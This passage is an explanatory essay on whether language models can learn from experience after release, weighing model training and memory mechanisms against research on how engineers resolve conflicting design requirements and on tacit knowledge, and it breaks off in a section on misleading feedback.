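# Can language models learn on the job? Manuals, experience and conflicting design requirements

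## The claim and the parts of a language model it concerns

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Companies now use these models for programming, office work and some engineering, which revives an old question about human work. The question is how much of a job a newcomer can learn by reading and how much only by doing it.

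Suppose a customer wants a pump housing that is lighter than the last one, withstands more pressure and costs less. Thinner walls save weight but weaken the part, and a stronger alloy restores the strength but raises the price. No housing meets all of the demands as written. An experienced engineer often finds a solution anyway, perhaps by noticing that the pressure requirement includes an unnecessary safety margin, and will usually credit years of practice more than any manual. One might therefore doubt that language models can ever acquire the engineer's skill, because they learn from documents and stop learning on the day of their release.

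### The argument

In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Resolving conflicting design requirements takes knowledge that documents do not hold.
2. People gain this knowledge by acting, seeing the results and revising what they do.
3. Training gives a language model mainly what documents and automatically checkable tasks contain.
4. After release, the model cannot assess what it meets, discard the rules that turn out wrong and permanently keep the change.

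Therefore current training cannot produce the ability.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made a widely read case for the part of the argument above about learning after release. The argument combines his case with a claim about what design work demands. Research on human expertise could show what documents leave out and how people make up for it at work, without studying language models. But developers revise those models every few months, so an answer that was right in 2024 about what training contains or what a released model can keep may be wrong now.

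Someone may accept all four premises and still doubt the conclusion. Even if people gain the knowledge through practice, it may have other sources. A model that has read ten thousand accounts of failed castings might infer something that no single account states. The model has also had a kind of practice before it starts the job, because in one stage of training it acts, receives a result and revises. The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "mainly" in the premise about training, and on how closely the practice in training resembles the job.

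### How developers make and release a model

The core of a language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed sequence of calculations that uses them to turn text into a prediction. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an account for general readers, describes each weight as the strength of a connection between two simple units, with a random starting value.

Training replaces the random numbers with useful ones. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, a program feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a fragment of one). The program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the word that actually came next would have received a higher probability. If p is the probability the model gave that word, training lowers the average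 of −log p over the whole collection. For each word, −log p is zero if the model was certain and correct, and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The model gains knowledge as a by-product, because weights that capture something about metal fatigue, for example, predict the next word in an engineering text better than weights that do not.

Pretraining takes far more text than any person reads. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in a February 2026 interview (*Dario Amodei*) that it uses trillions of tokens, and he called the difference from human learning a genuine puzzle.

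After pretraining, the model can continue any text, but customers want more than that. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on new material, such as questions paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Sometimes the score reflects which answers people preferred. In mathematics or programming, it can come from automatically checking the final answer against the known one or running tests on the code. Amodei described a progression from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks, and said that the aim is a general ability rather than a list of drilled skills. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, improvements now come increasingly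 from such refinement after the initial training.

After the developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed. Transformer gives one reason to keep them that way: if every user's feedback changed the model, malicious users could turn it racist, and well-meaning ones would gradually weaken its original training. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes an administrative obstacle. A released model gathers test reports, safety reviews and outside approvals, all of which refer to one exact set of weights and no longer describe the model if those weights change. Further training can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new material damages older abilities.

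Developers do issue new versions, and they can train them from the existing weights, mixing in some older text, rather than starting again from random weights. Transformer's article describes the process as retraining on all the old material plus the new, which a reader correctly disputed in the comments. Updating a model is still costly and risky.

A released model can use information that it never saw in training if somebody puts it in the context window. The window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including the user's question, the conversation so far and any attached files. Several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens, and Transformer equates two million with about 25 novels. Text in the window can change the model's behaviour a great deal without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Amodei, who sells such models, says they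 are very good at it.

### What becomes of one correction

In the pump housing example, an engineer asks a model for a wall thickness, and it proposes 3 millimetres, which the casting handbook allows. She replies that her foundry scraps one in five housings with walls under 4 millimetres, so the wall must be 4.

Her sentence is added to the conversation in the context window. The model computes its next reply with the same weights as before, but the text now contains her correction, and the new proposal has a 4-millimetre wall. If she then asks for a matching cover, it will probably also be 4 millimetres thick without her having to specify it. Patel reports the same effect from co-writing essays with a model. Its first paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote one and told the model so, its suggestion for the next paragraph was good. The weights stay exactly the same throughout, and praise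 would not have changed them either.

The correction can disappear while she is still working. When a conversation grows long, some products replace the earlier part with a summary to save space, and the summary may keep "wall: 4 mm" but drop the reason. Patel saw Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, often undo hard-won improvements because a summary had left out the reasons for them. Similarly, an engineer who asked for a lighter part might find the wall back at 3 millimetres.

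The context window empties when the session ends. The essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang* compares the result to a form of amnesia in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones. If the engineer starts a new conversation the next morning, the model still has the handbook's figure but no information about her foundry.

A user's correction is lost when the conversation ends unless something saves it. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. Such notes are a simple external memory, kept in a separate store. The software copies them into the context window of a later conversation when they seem relevant. The correction survives as a sentence that the model must read again each time. If the software does not fetch the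 note, or the note omits the reason for the correction, the model works as if the user had never written it.

Her remark could still reach a later model, though more slowly. If the developer's terms and the user's settings permit, the developer may keep the transcript and include it in that model's training data. The remark would then be one sentence among trillions of words, and there is no guarantee that the model would learn anything usable from it.

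### What "cannot" might mean

The argument's conclusion can mean two things, and people who argue about it are often defending different claims. It may mean that the trained model lacks the skill, so that even if it were given every relevant document about the pump housing on the day the model was released, it would resolve the conflict badly. Or it may mean that the trained model cannot acquire the skill at work, so that after a hundred housings for the same customer it does no better than on the first.

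A language model might handle design conflicts well in general but never learn how a particular foundry behaves. Another might start as a poor designer and improve with every job. A single well-chosen problem can show that a model lacks a skill, but only a sequence of jobs can show that it fails to learn.

An example from business software shows the difference between lacking a skill at release and being unable to learn it. In Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026), Kevin Li, a co-founder of the company, says that a leading model can only guess which of five conflicting data sources a finance team trusts. That is no doubt true, but a brilliant accountant would also have to guess on her first morning, and nobody would think less of her training unless she was still guessing months later. When knowledge belongs to one workplace, it is true but not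 very interesting that a model lacks the skill at release, so the claim worth disputing is that the model cannot learn it.

"Cannot" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that something is impossible in principle or only that it does not happen at present. Much of the published criticism supports only the second, weaker claim. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) states that current agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) cannot "reliably" improve from experience over long deployments, which allows that they may improve unreliably now and more reliably later. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark by more than 50 professionals in various fields, gives agents 120 tasks of five levels each, where later levels build on earlier ones. All the models had fixed weights but could save notes and procedures. The best system passed 47.67% of the levels and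 finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks. That is a poor record for an employee, though far from zero. A pass rate alone also does not show how much an agent learned, since it may fail a level that was too hard for it from the start.

The stronger statement, that a neural network's weights cannot change usefully once it is in use, already has a counterexample. Patel's later essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* cites Cursor Tab, a model that suggests edits to programmers and keeps training on which suggestions they accept, over more than 400 million requests a day. Patel argues that all those users teach the model the same narrow thing, and that one user's week of work supplies too little data for this method, so the obstacle he describes is the quantity of data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had made a similar argument in reply to the 2025 post. He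 wrote that models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but that they are improving at both and neither shortfall is a difference in kind.

Mark Girolami, another of Devotion's founders, likewise told Tech.eu that the failure to learn from an organisation's experience comes mainly from how companies design and deploy these systems, and not necessarily from a fundamental limit of their architecture. His company sells a remedy, so he has a commercial interest in this view. Still, the reasons for freezing a released model largely concern design and deployment. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists what a business would need before it let a deployed model routinely alter its own weights, including protection against corrupted data and a way to audit and reverse each change. Engineers might or might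 not manage to meet these conditions, but none of them is proof that such updating is impossible.

### Learning, defined by its result

Whether a released model can learn depends partly on what "learning" means. Transformer's article equates learning with a change in the weights. In that sense, a model with fixed weights cannot learn, so the premise about what happens after release is true by definition. Researchers long built similar restrictions into the term "continual learning", which means learning from a sequence of experiences while keeping what was learned before. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find that the classical work assumes that learning happens in a training stage before release, that its results are stored in the weights, and that it proceeds by the small numerical adjustments of ordinary training. They argue that these three assumptions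 are habits of the field, not part of its goal.

A definition by result avoids the difficulty. On-the-job learning is lasting improvement at a job that comes from doing it, by whatever mechanism. *Continual Learning Exam* offers notation that suits this. Let θ stand for the weights, s for whatever the system keeps outside them, such as notes, and e for the experience available at step n. An update U turns the old state into a new one:

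(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

When the weights stay fixed, this becomes

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

and only the stored material changes. Either form can count as learning, and neither does so automatically, because an update may be useless or harmful. What decides the matter is the gain: the system's score with its past experience minus its score on the same task without it. If a system with three months of notes scores 70 on a new housing and the same system with an empty notebook scores 55, the gain is 15 points. Measuring it this way keeps a model that was good from the start from passing as one that has learned.

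The definition still excludes several cases. A model that spends longer on a problem, or tries twenty answers and picks the best, may do better on that problem, but Hou and colleagues point out that such methods usually leave the system unchanged afterwards. If the engineer's correction vanishes with the session, the improvement does not last. A new version with better general training may improve at housings without having worked on any. An archive of old conversations does not count if it never affects a later design.

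Defining learning by its result includes a fixed model with a good set of notes, which some people will find too generous. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) uses the phrase in this sense, for an agent that improves through stored lessons while its weights stay fixed. All three authors work for the company that makes the memory system. Ian Murrin, Devotion's co-chief executive, objects in the Tech.eu article that a correction filed in a database is stored, not learned, since the model itself is no better than the day before. Under a definition by result, his objection becomes a testable prediction that the system with the foundry note should get the next pump housing right but go wrong on a valve body from the same foundry, since the note doesn't mention valve bodies.

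## How experienced designers resolve conflicting requirements

The argument's first premise is sound if engineers settle conflicting requirements mainly with unwritten knowledge. But if they often do so by calling the customer or reading a test log, a good part of the skill is knowing what to look for, and the premise needs narrowing.

### Contradictions, trade-offs and ambiguous requirements

Engineers use the word "conflict" for several situations that need different remedies. One is logical contradiction, where no possible object could satisfy both requirements. For example, a pump housing cannot be airtight and also have a permanently open vent. The only remedy is to withdraw or change one of the requirements.

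In a trade-off, improving a design on one goal worsens it on another, as when thinner walls make a housing lighter but weaker. If the customer wants a housing that weighs under 5 kilograms and holds 10 bar, hundreds of designs may meet both requirements, and the trade-off only limits how far each can exceed them. But sometimes no design in the design space, the set of designs that the current variables and constraints allow, can meet the customer's limits. Nickel (2021), in *Trade-offs in Design*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, calls this a null design space. It looks like a contradiction on paper, but a new alloy or a different shape can make the requirements achievable, whereas no alloy can make a vent both open and closed at once.

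An ambiguous requirement such as "Must withstand 10 bar" could refer to the working pressure, to a surge lasting a fraction of a second, or to a test pressure that already includes a safety margin. There may be no possible design under one reading and many under another, and the customer may not know that the requirement is ambiguous.

Nickel cites earlier research which found that design problems often start from specifications that are incomplete, contradictory or infeasible. Specifications are not labelled with the kind of conflict they contain, so part of the designer's work is to diagnose it.

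### Finding the best compromise, and what the calculation leaves out

Textbook methods for trade-offs begin by discarding designs that nobody should want. Suppose a designer scores each design on several goals, with higher scores better, and write fᵢ(x) for the score of design x on goal i. Design x dominates design y if

fᵢ(x) ≥ fᵢ(y) for every goal i, and fᵢ(x) > fᵢ(y) for at least one.

A design is Pareto-optimal if no available design dominates it. In an invented example, housing A weighs 3 kilograms and holds 10 bar, B weighs 4 kilograms and holds 14 bar, and C weighs 4 kilograms and holds 12 bar. B dominates C because it holds more pressure at the same weight. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both are Pareto-optimal. The set of all Pareto-optimal designs is the Pareto frontier, and moving along it improves one property only by worsening another.

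To choose among the designs on the frontier, many engineers use a decision matrix, a table in which they score each design on each goal and give each goal a weight. The total for design x is Σ wᵢsᵢ(x), where wᵢ is the weight of goal i and sᵢ(x) is the design's score on that goal. If design A scores 8 for lightness and 4 for strength, and design B scores 5 and 8, then weights of 0.6 for lightness and 0.4 for strength put A ahead by 6.4 to 6.2, but equal weights put B ahead by 6.5 to 6.0. The result therefore depends on the weights, which engineers must set using their own judgement.

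Both methods have a more serious limit. *Contextual influences on trade-offs in engineering design* (Nickel, Hurst and Duimering, 2024) points out that they can work only on variables that somebody has put into the model. If nobody listed the housing's rib pattern as a variable, a ribbed design might dominate every design on the calculated frontier. A calculated optimum is therefore optimal for one way of stating the problem. It can also be fragile. The paper cites Katz's finding that optimisation often pushes a design close to a "cliff", where a small change in one dimension causes a large loss of performance. For example, a housing that is optimal in the model may crack because the foundry cast its walls slightly thin.

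Some engineers have tried to write down ways to overcome trade-offs instead of balancing them. The best-known attempt is TRIZ, a Russian acronym for the theory of inventive problem solving. Genrich Altshuller and his team surveyed patents from around the world and extracted 40 "inventive principles" for resolving technical conflicts. In Nickel's example, a designer wants a faster train, but more speed takes more energy. TRIZ lists four principles for this kind of conflict. One of them, replacing a mechanical part with an electromagnetic one, suggests magnetic levitation, which removes the friction of wheels on rails.

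TRIZ counts against the strong version of the first premise, because its catalogue of ways to resolve engineering conflicts has been in print for about forty years. Nickel's criticisms weaken this objection. The method treats one conflict at a time, while a real system may have a dozen that interact. It also changes the solution but not the problem statement, so it is of little use when the specification is wrong.

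### An invented example: the sealed box

In an invented example, a customer orders a sealed, fanless electronics box with smooth walls, measuring 300 × 200 × 150 millimetres. It must shed 60 watts of heat, and the air inside may be at most 20 °C warmer than the air outside.

Heat leaves such a box at a rate of

Q = h × A × ΔT,

where A is the surface area, ΔT is the temperature difference between inside and outside, and h is the number of watts that each square metre passes per kelvin of difference. The six walls have a total area of

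A = 2 × (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.15) = 0.27 square metres.

If h is 8 watts per square metre per kelvin, the box sheds 8 × 0.27 × 20, or about 43 watts, at the permitted rise of 20 kelvins. At 60 watts, the air inside would settle about 28 kelvins above the surroundings, so no design meets the requirements as written.

An engineer who takes the written requirements as given can still help by plotting the trade-off between size and temperature and asking the customer to pick a point. Shedding 60 watts with a 20-kelvin temperature difference, for example, takes 0.375 square metres of wall, which makes the box about 18% larger in each dimension and nearly two-thirds larger in volume. But if the box has to fit an existing slot in a machine, none of the points that keep the electronics cool will work.

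Another designer asks where the 60-watt figure comes from, and the customer's electrical engineer finds that it is a peak. The equipment draws 60 watts for up to two minutes at a time but averages 35 watts over any ten minutes. At a steady 35 watts, the air inside settles about 16 kelvins above the surroundings, well within the limit.

She still has to check the peaks. Suppose the box and its contents take 2,700 joules to warm by one kelvin, about as much as 3 kilograms of aluminium would. Starting from a rise of 16 kelvins, two minutes at 60 watts would bring it to about 17, and reaching 20 would take roughly eight minutes. This estimate treats everything in the box as one temperature. A small, hot component could warm the air near it faster, so she would also want a test. She has the customer restate the requirement as an average of 35 watts over ten minutes, with peaks of 60 watts lasting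 no more than two minutes. The box now passes with its original dimensions.

The formula is in any textbook on heat transfer, and the load figures were in the customer's own records. The designer contributed the suspicion that a round number in a specification might be a peak. She may well have learned this from practice, although a manual could include it in one sentence. It is harder for a manual to explain when to be suspicious, because a specification has hundreds of numbers and she can't query them all. Her question also might not have helped. If the equipment had really drawn 60 watts all day, there would still have been no design that met every requirement, and the customer would have had to give something up.

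### Seven ways of responding to a trade-off

Real designers do change the problem in this way. *Manipulating the design space to resolve trade-offs* (Nickel, Duimering and Hurst, 2022) observes that research on trade-offs traditionally assumed a fixed problem, and proposes a theory of how designers alter the boundaries and structure of the design space. In his thesis, Nickel compared the theory with 11 cases from interviews with nine designers, and sorted what they had done, or considered doing, into seven types of response.

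Three of the responses, surrendering, prioritising and satisficing, leave the design space as it is. The president of a student robotics team considered surrendering when the team could not both build its robots in time for a competition and give new members practice in making parts. The sponsors expected the team to attend, so it prioritised the competition over the teaching. Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means taking the first option that meets every requirement. A designer of refrigeration systems tried this when his compressors turned out to be too small for the cooling load. He chose a larger one, which supplied enough cooling but drew more power than the regulations allowed.

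Other designers moved a boundary. One was building an app to tell passengers with disabilities about broken lifts and closures in a city's public transport. Company rules required data with no delay, but the only source the team could connect before a government deadline had a two-hour delay. The designer estimated that 80% of riders would be unaffected, and management granted an exemption. Nickel calls this negotiating, and uses "clarifying" for cases where the boundary existed only in the designer's mind. In one such case, during the pandemic, a designer could not buy the size 9 valves that his company's standards led him to specify. The manufacturer offered size 7, which he expected to be too small. He ran a simulation and found that the smaller valve met every requirement, with a higher pressure loss that was still within the company's limit.

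The last two responses change the variables. After the larger compressor failed, the refrigeration designer added a device that controls the compressors' speed, a variable that was not in the original problem. Running them faster gave enough cooling within the power limit. He lost the efficiency he had gained from the larger compressor, but the system stayed above its minimum. Nickel calls this expanding the design space. The other response, reconstructing the design space, replaces the measures by which people judge the design. A start-up's delivery robots kept breaking down, and the team argued about whether to send parts out for manufacture early or spend longer improving them. The chief executive pointed out that every week without working robots cost the company about $25,000. The team could then judge both reliability and speed by one measure, the cost to the company. This made the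 decision easier for them, although the robots were no better and the trade-off between time and reliability remained.

The sealed box example is the most similar to the valve example. The real heat load never changed, and the designer corrected a false belief about it. But this false belief was in the specification, so she needed another person's agreement before she could act on what she had found.

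These cases show that designers change the problem and that this sometimes works. They do not show how often, because the way Nickel found his interviewees would have left out most failed attempts to reframe a problem. In his recruitment message, he asked for people who had faced a difficult trade-off, especially those who had resolved it without giving up much. After the fourth interview, he also replaced "trade-off" with "conflict" in the instructions, because people were taking "trade-off" to mean that they had sacrificed one goal for another.

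### Where designers get the missing information

In a 2024 article, Nickel and colleagues examined what made the trade-offs easier or harder to resolve. In each interview, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes, the designer first described the situation and listed every person, rule, technology or other factor that had influenced it. The researchers then asked for a concrete example of how each factor had helped and how it had hindered. They applied 93 descriptive codes to the resulting 325 excerpts and grouped the codes into nine themes, including complexity, limits on the designer's authority, earlier decisions, expertise, prototypes and the timing of information. Each theme occurred in at least five of the nine interviews.

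The main finding is that a project's surroundings both create trade-offs and supply the information that resolves them, and sometimes one influence does both. A decision to seek a particular certification left an electronics designer with perhaps 5 to 10% of the parts on the market that could do the job. But strict rules also helped a medical equipment designer choose a surface finish quickly, because only about three were approved. Another designer took over a problem that an earlier team had failed to solve. The team helped by explaining what had gone wrong, but they also discouraged the designer by wrongly insisting that the problem couldn't be solved.

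Much of the useful information came from people who were not designers. The future operator of one device joined a brainstorming session and vetoed several ideas that the engineers thought mechanically sound, because she could not have used them. Other teams learned from crude cardboard models. One designer found badly written requirements helpful because they forced the team to ask more questions, and it probably learned more than it would have from a well-written list. Only one of the nine designers had tried any of the quantitative methods common in the literature on trade-offs.

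This weakens the first premise as it stands. In many of these cases, the designers resolved the conflict with a fact about one project that somebody else knew, or that nobody knew until they built a model. The engineers asked the operator what she could use, which they would not have learned from ten more years in the profession.

Expertise still mattered to the designers interviewed. In the thesis, Nickel tagged 74 influences as familiarity with the kind of problem, while the next most frequent tag had 33. The designers described 54 of the 74 as helpful. These counts are only suggestive because the tag combines the designer's own experience with that of colleagues and consultants. In the later article, Nickel and colleagues also decline to draw conclusions from such counts because of the kind of study it was.

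Nine interviews are also a small base for claims about experienced professionals. The designers reported between 3 and 11 years of experience, but four had only three years, and two described work on student teams. All had trained at the same university. The study had no comparison group of beginners, so it cannot show that experience caused any of the successes. It relies on what the designers remembered and chose to tell, although asking for specific examples made it harder for them to give a flattering account. The thesis and the article count as one body of evidence because their descriptions of the participants match and both report the same number of cases.

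*CritiqueCrew* (2026) describes interface designers as mediators between engineering, business and the user's interests, much as in the Waterloo interviews. But *What I Wish I had Known When I Began Building Astronomical Instruments* (2026) suggests that questioning the specification is far from universal. It warns scientists that engineers are trained to work from a list of requirements, often have several projects and little time, and may stop once they meet the minimum, even where a few more dollars would have bought ten times the performance. It advises scientists to explain the goal behind the numbers. This is one instrument builder's impression, but it makes the customer partly responsible for a good resolution.

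### What changes with experience

In *Understanding the differences between how novice and experienced designers approach design tasks*, Ahmed, Wallace and Blessing (2003) compared the two groups by observing them at work. They wanted to know what support to give novices, and noted that nobody understood how designers apply their experience. In a follow-up, *Identifying and supporting the knowledge needs of novice designers*, Ahmed and Wallace (2004) cite a finding from the aerospace industry that novices were aware of what they needed to know in only 35% of their queries.

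If that figure holds outside aerospace, it is highly relevant to the sealed box. A novice could have obtained the load data as easily as anyone else, but would first have had to see that the load was worth asking about. Cynthia Atman and colleagues, as summarised in *Creating and validating a model to support aerospace engineering students*, similarly found that students spend less time than expert designers working out the scope of a problem, and gather less information and fewer kinds of it. Neither result shows whether the experts learned to ask on the job or had always done so, since those who never asked may have left the profession.

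*Expertise in Professional Design* (Cross, 2018) is the broadest review, covering research since the late 1960s on architects, engineers and product designers. Its central finding is that experts start work on a solution before the problem is fully defined. They decide early which features matter, a step called framing, and they quickly propose a partial solution to find out what the problem is. For example, a sketch of a pump housing might show that a bolt sits where the wall has to be thin, raising a question about the bolt that the specification doesn't cover. Designers then develop the problem and the solution together. Experienced designers even feel free to change the client's stated goals and constraints.

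Experience with the particular kind of problem seems to matter. Cross reports that Lloyd and Scott found that experienced engineers who had met a similar problem before tended to begin with a possible solution, while the others began by analysing the problem. Ullman, Dietterich and Stauffer found that mechanical engineers worked under more constraints than the brief gave them. The engineers added some from their own knowledge of the field and derived the rest while working through a particular idea.

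Most of this evidence comes from protocol studies, in which a designer talks aloud while doing a short, artificial task. These studies show behaviour that interviews miss, but their samples are tiny. Two of the studies Cross relies on for his account of creative moments followed one person each, an engineer and an architect. A third compared two architects, one of whom had damage to the right prefrontal cortex. The patient's knowledge of architecture was intact and he used it well to analyse the task, but he could not turn the analysis into an adequate design. One patient is very limited evidence, but the case suggests that professional knowledge, written or unwritten, is not enough by itself to produce a design.

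Famous designers' accounts of their own methods are even weaker evidence. Philippe Starck said that the idea for his best-known lemon squeezer came to him in a vision while he was eating squid. Researchers who examined his sketches on the restaurant's placemat explained the design as a shape he borrowed from his plate and refined with the help of other objects he remembered. Cross warns that designers' reports may be biased, incomplete or limited by what they can put into words. The same caution applies to an engineer who credits her skill to years of practice, because she may be right without having any way to check.

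Practice can also make designers worse at resolving conflicts. Ullman and his colleagues often saw engineers discover a major fault in a proposal and patch it when they should have started again. According to Cross, experts sometimes change goals and constraints for the same reason, to avoid abandoning a favourite idea. In an experiment by Jansson and Smith, experienced mechanical engineers who saw a picture of an existing solution along with the brief included many more of its features in their designs than engineers who had only the brief. Engineers with more practice remember more existing solutions, which may influence their designs in the same way.

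Designers can form this attachment early in their careers. One consultant whom Nickel and colleagues interviewed, who had three years of experience, had nearly finished a device when new requirements arrived. The team was furious, but when they asked themselves why, they concluded that the new requirements were reasonable and that they were angry because they had grown fond of a design that no longer met them.

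## What experience teaches that written documents do not

An engineer who says that no manual could have taught her the job may mean that nobody has written down what she knows, or that it is written down but reading it would not have enabled her to do the work. A language model's prospects differ in the two cases, and the argument's first two premises do not distinguish between them.

### Knowing how and knowing that

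In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Ryle (1945) argued against the idea that skill consists of knowing true statements. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent learns to recite them all but still plays badly. During a game, he may not think of the right maxim, or may not see how it applies.

Giving the opponent a rule for applying the maxims would not ensure that he plays well, because he could apply that rule badly too. He would then need another rule for applying that one, and so on without end. At some point a player has to act well without consulting another statement. Similarly, in the sealed box example, a novice might know by heart that a load figure can be a peak and still overlook the 60 watts.

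Ryle thinks one can always say, at least in principle, why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he regards recipes and manuals as principles extracted from good practice. They help learners, but learners become skilled by practicing, with examples to follow and criticism to correct their mistakes. He distinguishes this training from drill, which produces only blind habit. Someone who has trained properly can judge their own performance and improve on their instructions.

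This supports the second premise only in part. Ryle's learner has to practise, but a pupil can do exercises under a critic without ever holding the job. A language model is also not obviously in the chess opponent's position, because pretraining rewards it for continuing text well, which is a performance rather than a recital of maxims. Philosophers also disagree about Ryle's division. Snowdon, in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, questions whether there are really two types of knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that much of the recent debate misreads Ryle. The chess example does not depend on how that dispute ends, because it requires only that people can recite advice they can't use.

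### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, or cannot fully state. The term comes from the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi. The standard example in Polanyi (1962), *Tacit Knowing*, is a cyclist who keeps her balance but cannot say how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. Polanyi argues that we rely on many details while attending to the whole they make up. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke.

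Recognition works the same way, and it is closer to design than cycling is. Polanyi mentions that British police assembled a suspect's likeness from a file of 550 facial features. A witness who would know the man at a glance could produce only a rough clue from the file. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but Polanyi considers the list useless until the student has learned to apply it at the bedside.

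Polanyi accepts that investigators can sometimes identify the details that people rely on but cannot name. In one kind of experiment, people saw nonsense syllables, some of which were followed by an electric shock. They began to anticipate the shocks but named the wrong syllables when asked. Once told which syllables mattered, they could observe them easily. Polanyi sees a harder problem in teaching, because an instruction works only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry it out. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher did not manage to say.

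Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not describe how. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter questioned them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some absent from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. A training programme for new nurses followed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), which recounts the case, reports that the programme spread widely, but not how much it improved the nurses' performance. The case shows that a skill nobody can explain now may be explained a few years later.

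### Which kind design judgment needs

The sociologist Harry Collins began by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. His *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps it from becoming explicit. Relational tacit knowledge could be stated, but someone may be keeping it secret or may not realise that the other person needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle, and Collins thinks science could in principle make it explicit. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and its practices, and he sees no foreseeable way to make it explicit. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but judging how far a loaf may vary depends on what people accept.

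He adds that all three usually occur together and feel alike to people who lack them, because the only way to get them is to spend time with people who have them. So an engineer's impression that she learned something "only by experience" is poor evidence that no one could have written it down.

Much of the knowledge that resolved the design conflicts in the Waterloo interviews was relational, such as the operator's knowledge of what she could not use. The foundry's trouble with walls under 4 millimetres is also relational knowledge, which the supervisor may never mention because she assumes that everyone knows. Somatic knowledge matters more to the machinist than to the person who specifies the part. Noticing that a load figure looks wrong is similar to the nurses' recognition of a sick infant, which interviewers, with patience, partly put into writing.

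Collective knowledge is a smaller but important part of what experience teaches. People in a trade understand the limits of requirements such as "smooth" or "reliable" without ever defining them, and a designer who asks for an exemption has to judge which rules people at the company really enforce. If Collins is right, documents cannot supply this knowledge. The first premise is then strong for a few judgments and weak for many others, where the documents lack the knowledge only because nobody has asked for it.

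### When practice produces trustworthy intuition

The second premise is that people learn from what they do, and research on intuition shows when they can. Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of expert judgment and Klein its successes, and they were surprised to agree on most points. In his early work, Klein found that fire commanders usually considered only one course of action. A commander recognized a familiar pattern in the situation, imagined carrying out the plan it suggested, and changed or dropped the plan if he foresaw a problem. Later studies found the same process among other professionals, including system designers. Kahneman and Klein both adopt Herbert Simon's view that such intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation helps a person retrieve something from memory.

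Recognition depends on what a person has learned from experience, so Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for it to be reliable. The environment must have stable relationships between cues a person could identify and later events or the outcomes of possible actions. The person must also have had enough opportunity to learn these relationships, through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. They cite a review by Shanteau, which found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, personnel selectors and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they were expert in some of their tasks and not in others. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions one can specify.

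Design meets the condition of regularity fairly well, since metal fatigues the same way every year. The speed and clarity of feedback depend on the question. The designer of a pump housing learns its weight the same day, the result of a pressure test within weeks and the foundry's scrap rate within months. A fatigue crack may take eight years to appear. By then she may work elsewhere, and the crack could be due to the design, the casting or the customer's misuse. So her intuition about what a foundry can cast may deserve trust while her intuition about service life does not, and she will probably feel equally sure of both. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy.

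Rare failures make the problem worse, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose that housings made by one rule of thumb have a 1% chance of failing within ten years, and those made by a worse rule a 3% chance. An engineer designs 50 housings and hears of every failure. The chance that she hears of none is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 under the better rule and 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22 under the worse one.

More than a fifth of the engineers who use the worse rule will have a perfect record after ten years, while about two-fifths of those who use the better rule will have seen at least one failure. An engineer therefore cannot reliably work out which rule she has from her own 50 cases, however carefully she reflects on them. A manufacturer with records of 5,000 housings under each rule would expect about 50 failures under the better rule and 150 under the worse, and would almost certainly notice the difference.

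The engineers Klein had studied tended to refuse judgments outside their competence. Structural engineers, for example, knew when to call in a chemical engineer. Kahneman and Klein praise this caution and associate it with professions that have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. But an engineer who knows where her field ends could still be wrong about service life, which is inside it.

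### False lessons

Practice can also teach false lessons. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments whose feedback misleads. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each one by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he infected them.

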